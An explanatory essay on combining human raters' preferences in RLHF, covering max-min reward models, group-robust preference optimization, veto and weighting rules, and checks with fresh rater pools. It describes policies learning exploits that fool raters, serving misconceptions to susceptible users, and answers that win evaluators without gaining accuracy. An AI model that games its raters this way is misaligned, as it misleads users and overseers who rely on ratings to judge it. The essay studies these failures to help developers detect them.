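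Raters' ordinary inconsistency also widens the spread of ratings, so the method may discourage answers that are hard to judge as well as those that divide people. It doesn't discourage an exploit that fools all raters equally, just as penalizing disagreement within an ensemble doesn't stop exploits that fool all its members.

The normal version can also make a large benefit look like a risk. Suppose mentioning the Pell Grant lowers utility by 0.1 points for 80% of students and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average gain is 1.92. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread has a first percentile of −7.5, although nobody loses more than 0.1. Ten separate scores can represent such a lopsided distribution more accurately.

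### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can instead train the policy to serve the least satisfied group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group u its own reward model r_u and

maximize min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This objective is based on the egalitarian rule that society should maximize the welfare of its worst-off members. *MPO* (2025) connects it to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, whose weights are always the least favourable to the policy.

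The method learns the groups from the labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update raises the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest average.

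Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and raters simulated by GPT-4. The algorithm sorted all the raters correctly after four rounds. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were the same size, but only 42% when the first group was ten times as large. The next table shows the trained policies' win rates over the original model, judged by the second group's preferences.

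| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The max-min policy's reward models were apparently trained on data from equally large groups, so the fairest comparison is the equal-groups column, where the advantage is 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the evidence for an advantage is weak.

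Max-min training doesn't necessarily reject the exploit in the 30% case. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the exploit scores 2.94 points higher than the honest answer with the susceptible group and 0.41 points lower with the others. If both reward models score the honest answer at zero, any use of the exploit lowers the worse-off group's reward, so the policy avoids it. But preference labels determine only differences between scores, so both models could instead score the exploit at zero. The honest answer would then score −2.94 with the susceptible group, which would become the worse-off group. Without a divergence penalty, the best policy would always use the exploit.

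Approval rates have the same problem. The 40% in the opening table is the exploit's win rate against honest answers, which win half of their comparisons with one another. If more than about 18% of the rivals also contain the exploit, the honest answer's approval in its least favourable group falls below the exploit's, so a rule that protects the worst-off group favours the misconception. To reject the exploit reliably, a developer has to make honesty the default and allow a departure only if every group accepts it.

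*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to direct preference optimization. The method minimizes the largest loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the policy's implied scores fit that group's labels. At each step, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with higher accumulated losses.

If the policy has to treat both groups alike, this rule neither rewards nor penalizes the exploit. Both groups have the same loss when the exploit and the honest answer have equal scores. Scoring the exploit higher raises the loss for the raters who prefer honesty, and scoring the honest answer higher raises it for the susceptible raters. The largest loss is therefore smallest when the scores are equal, so the policy keeps using the exploit in 10% of its answers.

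However, Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt. The policy can then fit both groups by giving the exploit to susceptible users and the honest answer to everyone else. In that setting, protecting the worst-off group doesn't prevent targeted exploits.

In their main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved the fit for the worst-fitted countries and narrowed the gap between countries. They acknowledge that it may lower average performance, and that it offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. The experiment measured fit to each country's opinions, so it didn't test resistance to exploits.

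Any rule based on groups also needs groups that differ in susceptibility. If 30% of the people in every country fall for the exploit, it wins 56.5% of the labels in each one, so grouping by country doesn't help. Learning the groups from labels may not help either, because the algorithm may sort people by a more noticeable difference, such as how much detail they like.

### When the minority has a real need

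The main objection to these rules is that an exploit and a valuable response can receive the same votes. Suppose an answer mentions the Pell Grant. The 30% of students who need the money choose that answer 95% of the time, and the other 70%, whom the grant doesn't concern, choose it 40% of the time. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group gains 2.94 points and the second loses 0.41, for an average gain of 0.60. Pooling the labels would keep the mention, but counting settled preferences or requiring every group's consent would remove it.

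The labels don't distinguish the Pell Grant answer from the exploit, because they don't show that the students are right about what helps them and that the raters who think muscle turns into fat are wrong. The developer needs outside information to know this, and Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores can't reveal shared error has a similar implication.

Giving each group a veto creates the opposite problem, because a small group with a mistaken belief can block a correct answer. Suppose 97% of raters choose the correct answer 95% of the time, but the other 3% choose it only 10% of the time. The answer wins 92% of pooled labels, but the 3% can still veto it. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar policy, in which a model refuses a request if any users think it should refuse.

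Malicious raters could exploit such a veto. If 1% of raters lie, they can change a pooled win rate by at most one percentage point, but they can block any response they dislike if the developer treats them as a separate group. Forming such a group is easier when the developer learns the groups from labels and allows many of them, because raters who coordinate unusual answers will look alike. Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences when the developer pools them with Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

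Ramesh and colleagues suggest trading worst-group performance against average performance. A simple version for approval rates would give weight w to the least favourable group and 1 − w to the pooled win rate:

| Weight w on the least favourable group | Exploit | Correct answer opposed by 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 52.4% | 72% |
| 0.45 | 49.1% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 44.1% | 31% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 10% |

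The rule rejects the exploit and keeps the correct answer only at weights between about 0.40 and 0.51. At those weights, it also rejects the Pell Grant answer, because that answer received the same votes as the exploit.

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing suitable raters and rules for each. For the question about muscle, people with medical knowledge could judge whether an answer is correct and a broader panel could judge its tone, so that a popular misconception wouldn't affect the correctness ratings. For college advice, a developer who wants raters to represent the public might give extra weight to students from low-income families. Coyne thinks such weighting may be appropriate when raters provide evidence about a community or have authority to speak for it, but not when they merely apply the developers' own standards. Dividing annotation this way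 works best when the developer can separate the facts in a response from matters of taste.

### Checking with fresh raters

Whatever rule a developer uses to combine raters, a second pool of raters can reveal whether the policy has learned exploits specific to the first pool. The developer divides the raters at random before collecting any labels, then trains the reward model and policy using only the first pool. Both pools then compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

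| Who judges the answers | Trained policy's win rate | Likely reason for the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 75% | |
| First pool, new ratings | 68% | The reward model misjudged its own raters |
| Second pool | 60% | The policy learned the first pool's peculiarities |
| Experts with verified answers | 50% | Both pools make the same mistakes |

New ratings from the first pool are necessary because a drop between the reward model and the second pool could have either of the first two causes. Even a drop between the pools doesn't prove that the policy learned an exploit, because the first pool might just prefer shorter answers. Someone has to read the responses on which the pools differ most to find out what the policy learned.

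Small drops can matter. In the earlier example of a 20-person panel with four susceptible raters, the exploit wins 51% of the panel's labels but only 48.25% of the population's. Having an 80% chance of detecting that 2.75-point drop, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 5,200 comparisons from each pool. The second pool would also need hundreds of raters, because a smaller one might also overrepresent susceptible people by chance.

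A developer who tries many policies and keeps the one the second pool rates highest is optimizing against that pool too, and needs a third pool for the final check. Raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same errors. If the first pool had a minute per answer, giving the second pool more time and access to reference works would expose mistakes caused by haste.

Chakraborty and colleagues held out 10 of the 40 simulated raters in each group, but used them to test whether the reward models could sort new raters into groups. Wen and colleagues came closer to testing a policy on new raters in their experiment on questions about long passages, because the evaluators were not the people whose votes had trained the general reward model. The policy's answers appealed to these evaluators too, and only a comparison with the known correct answers showed that accuracy had barely changed.
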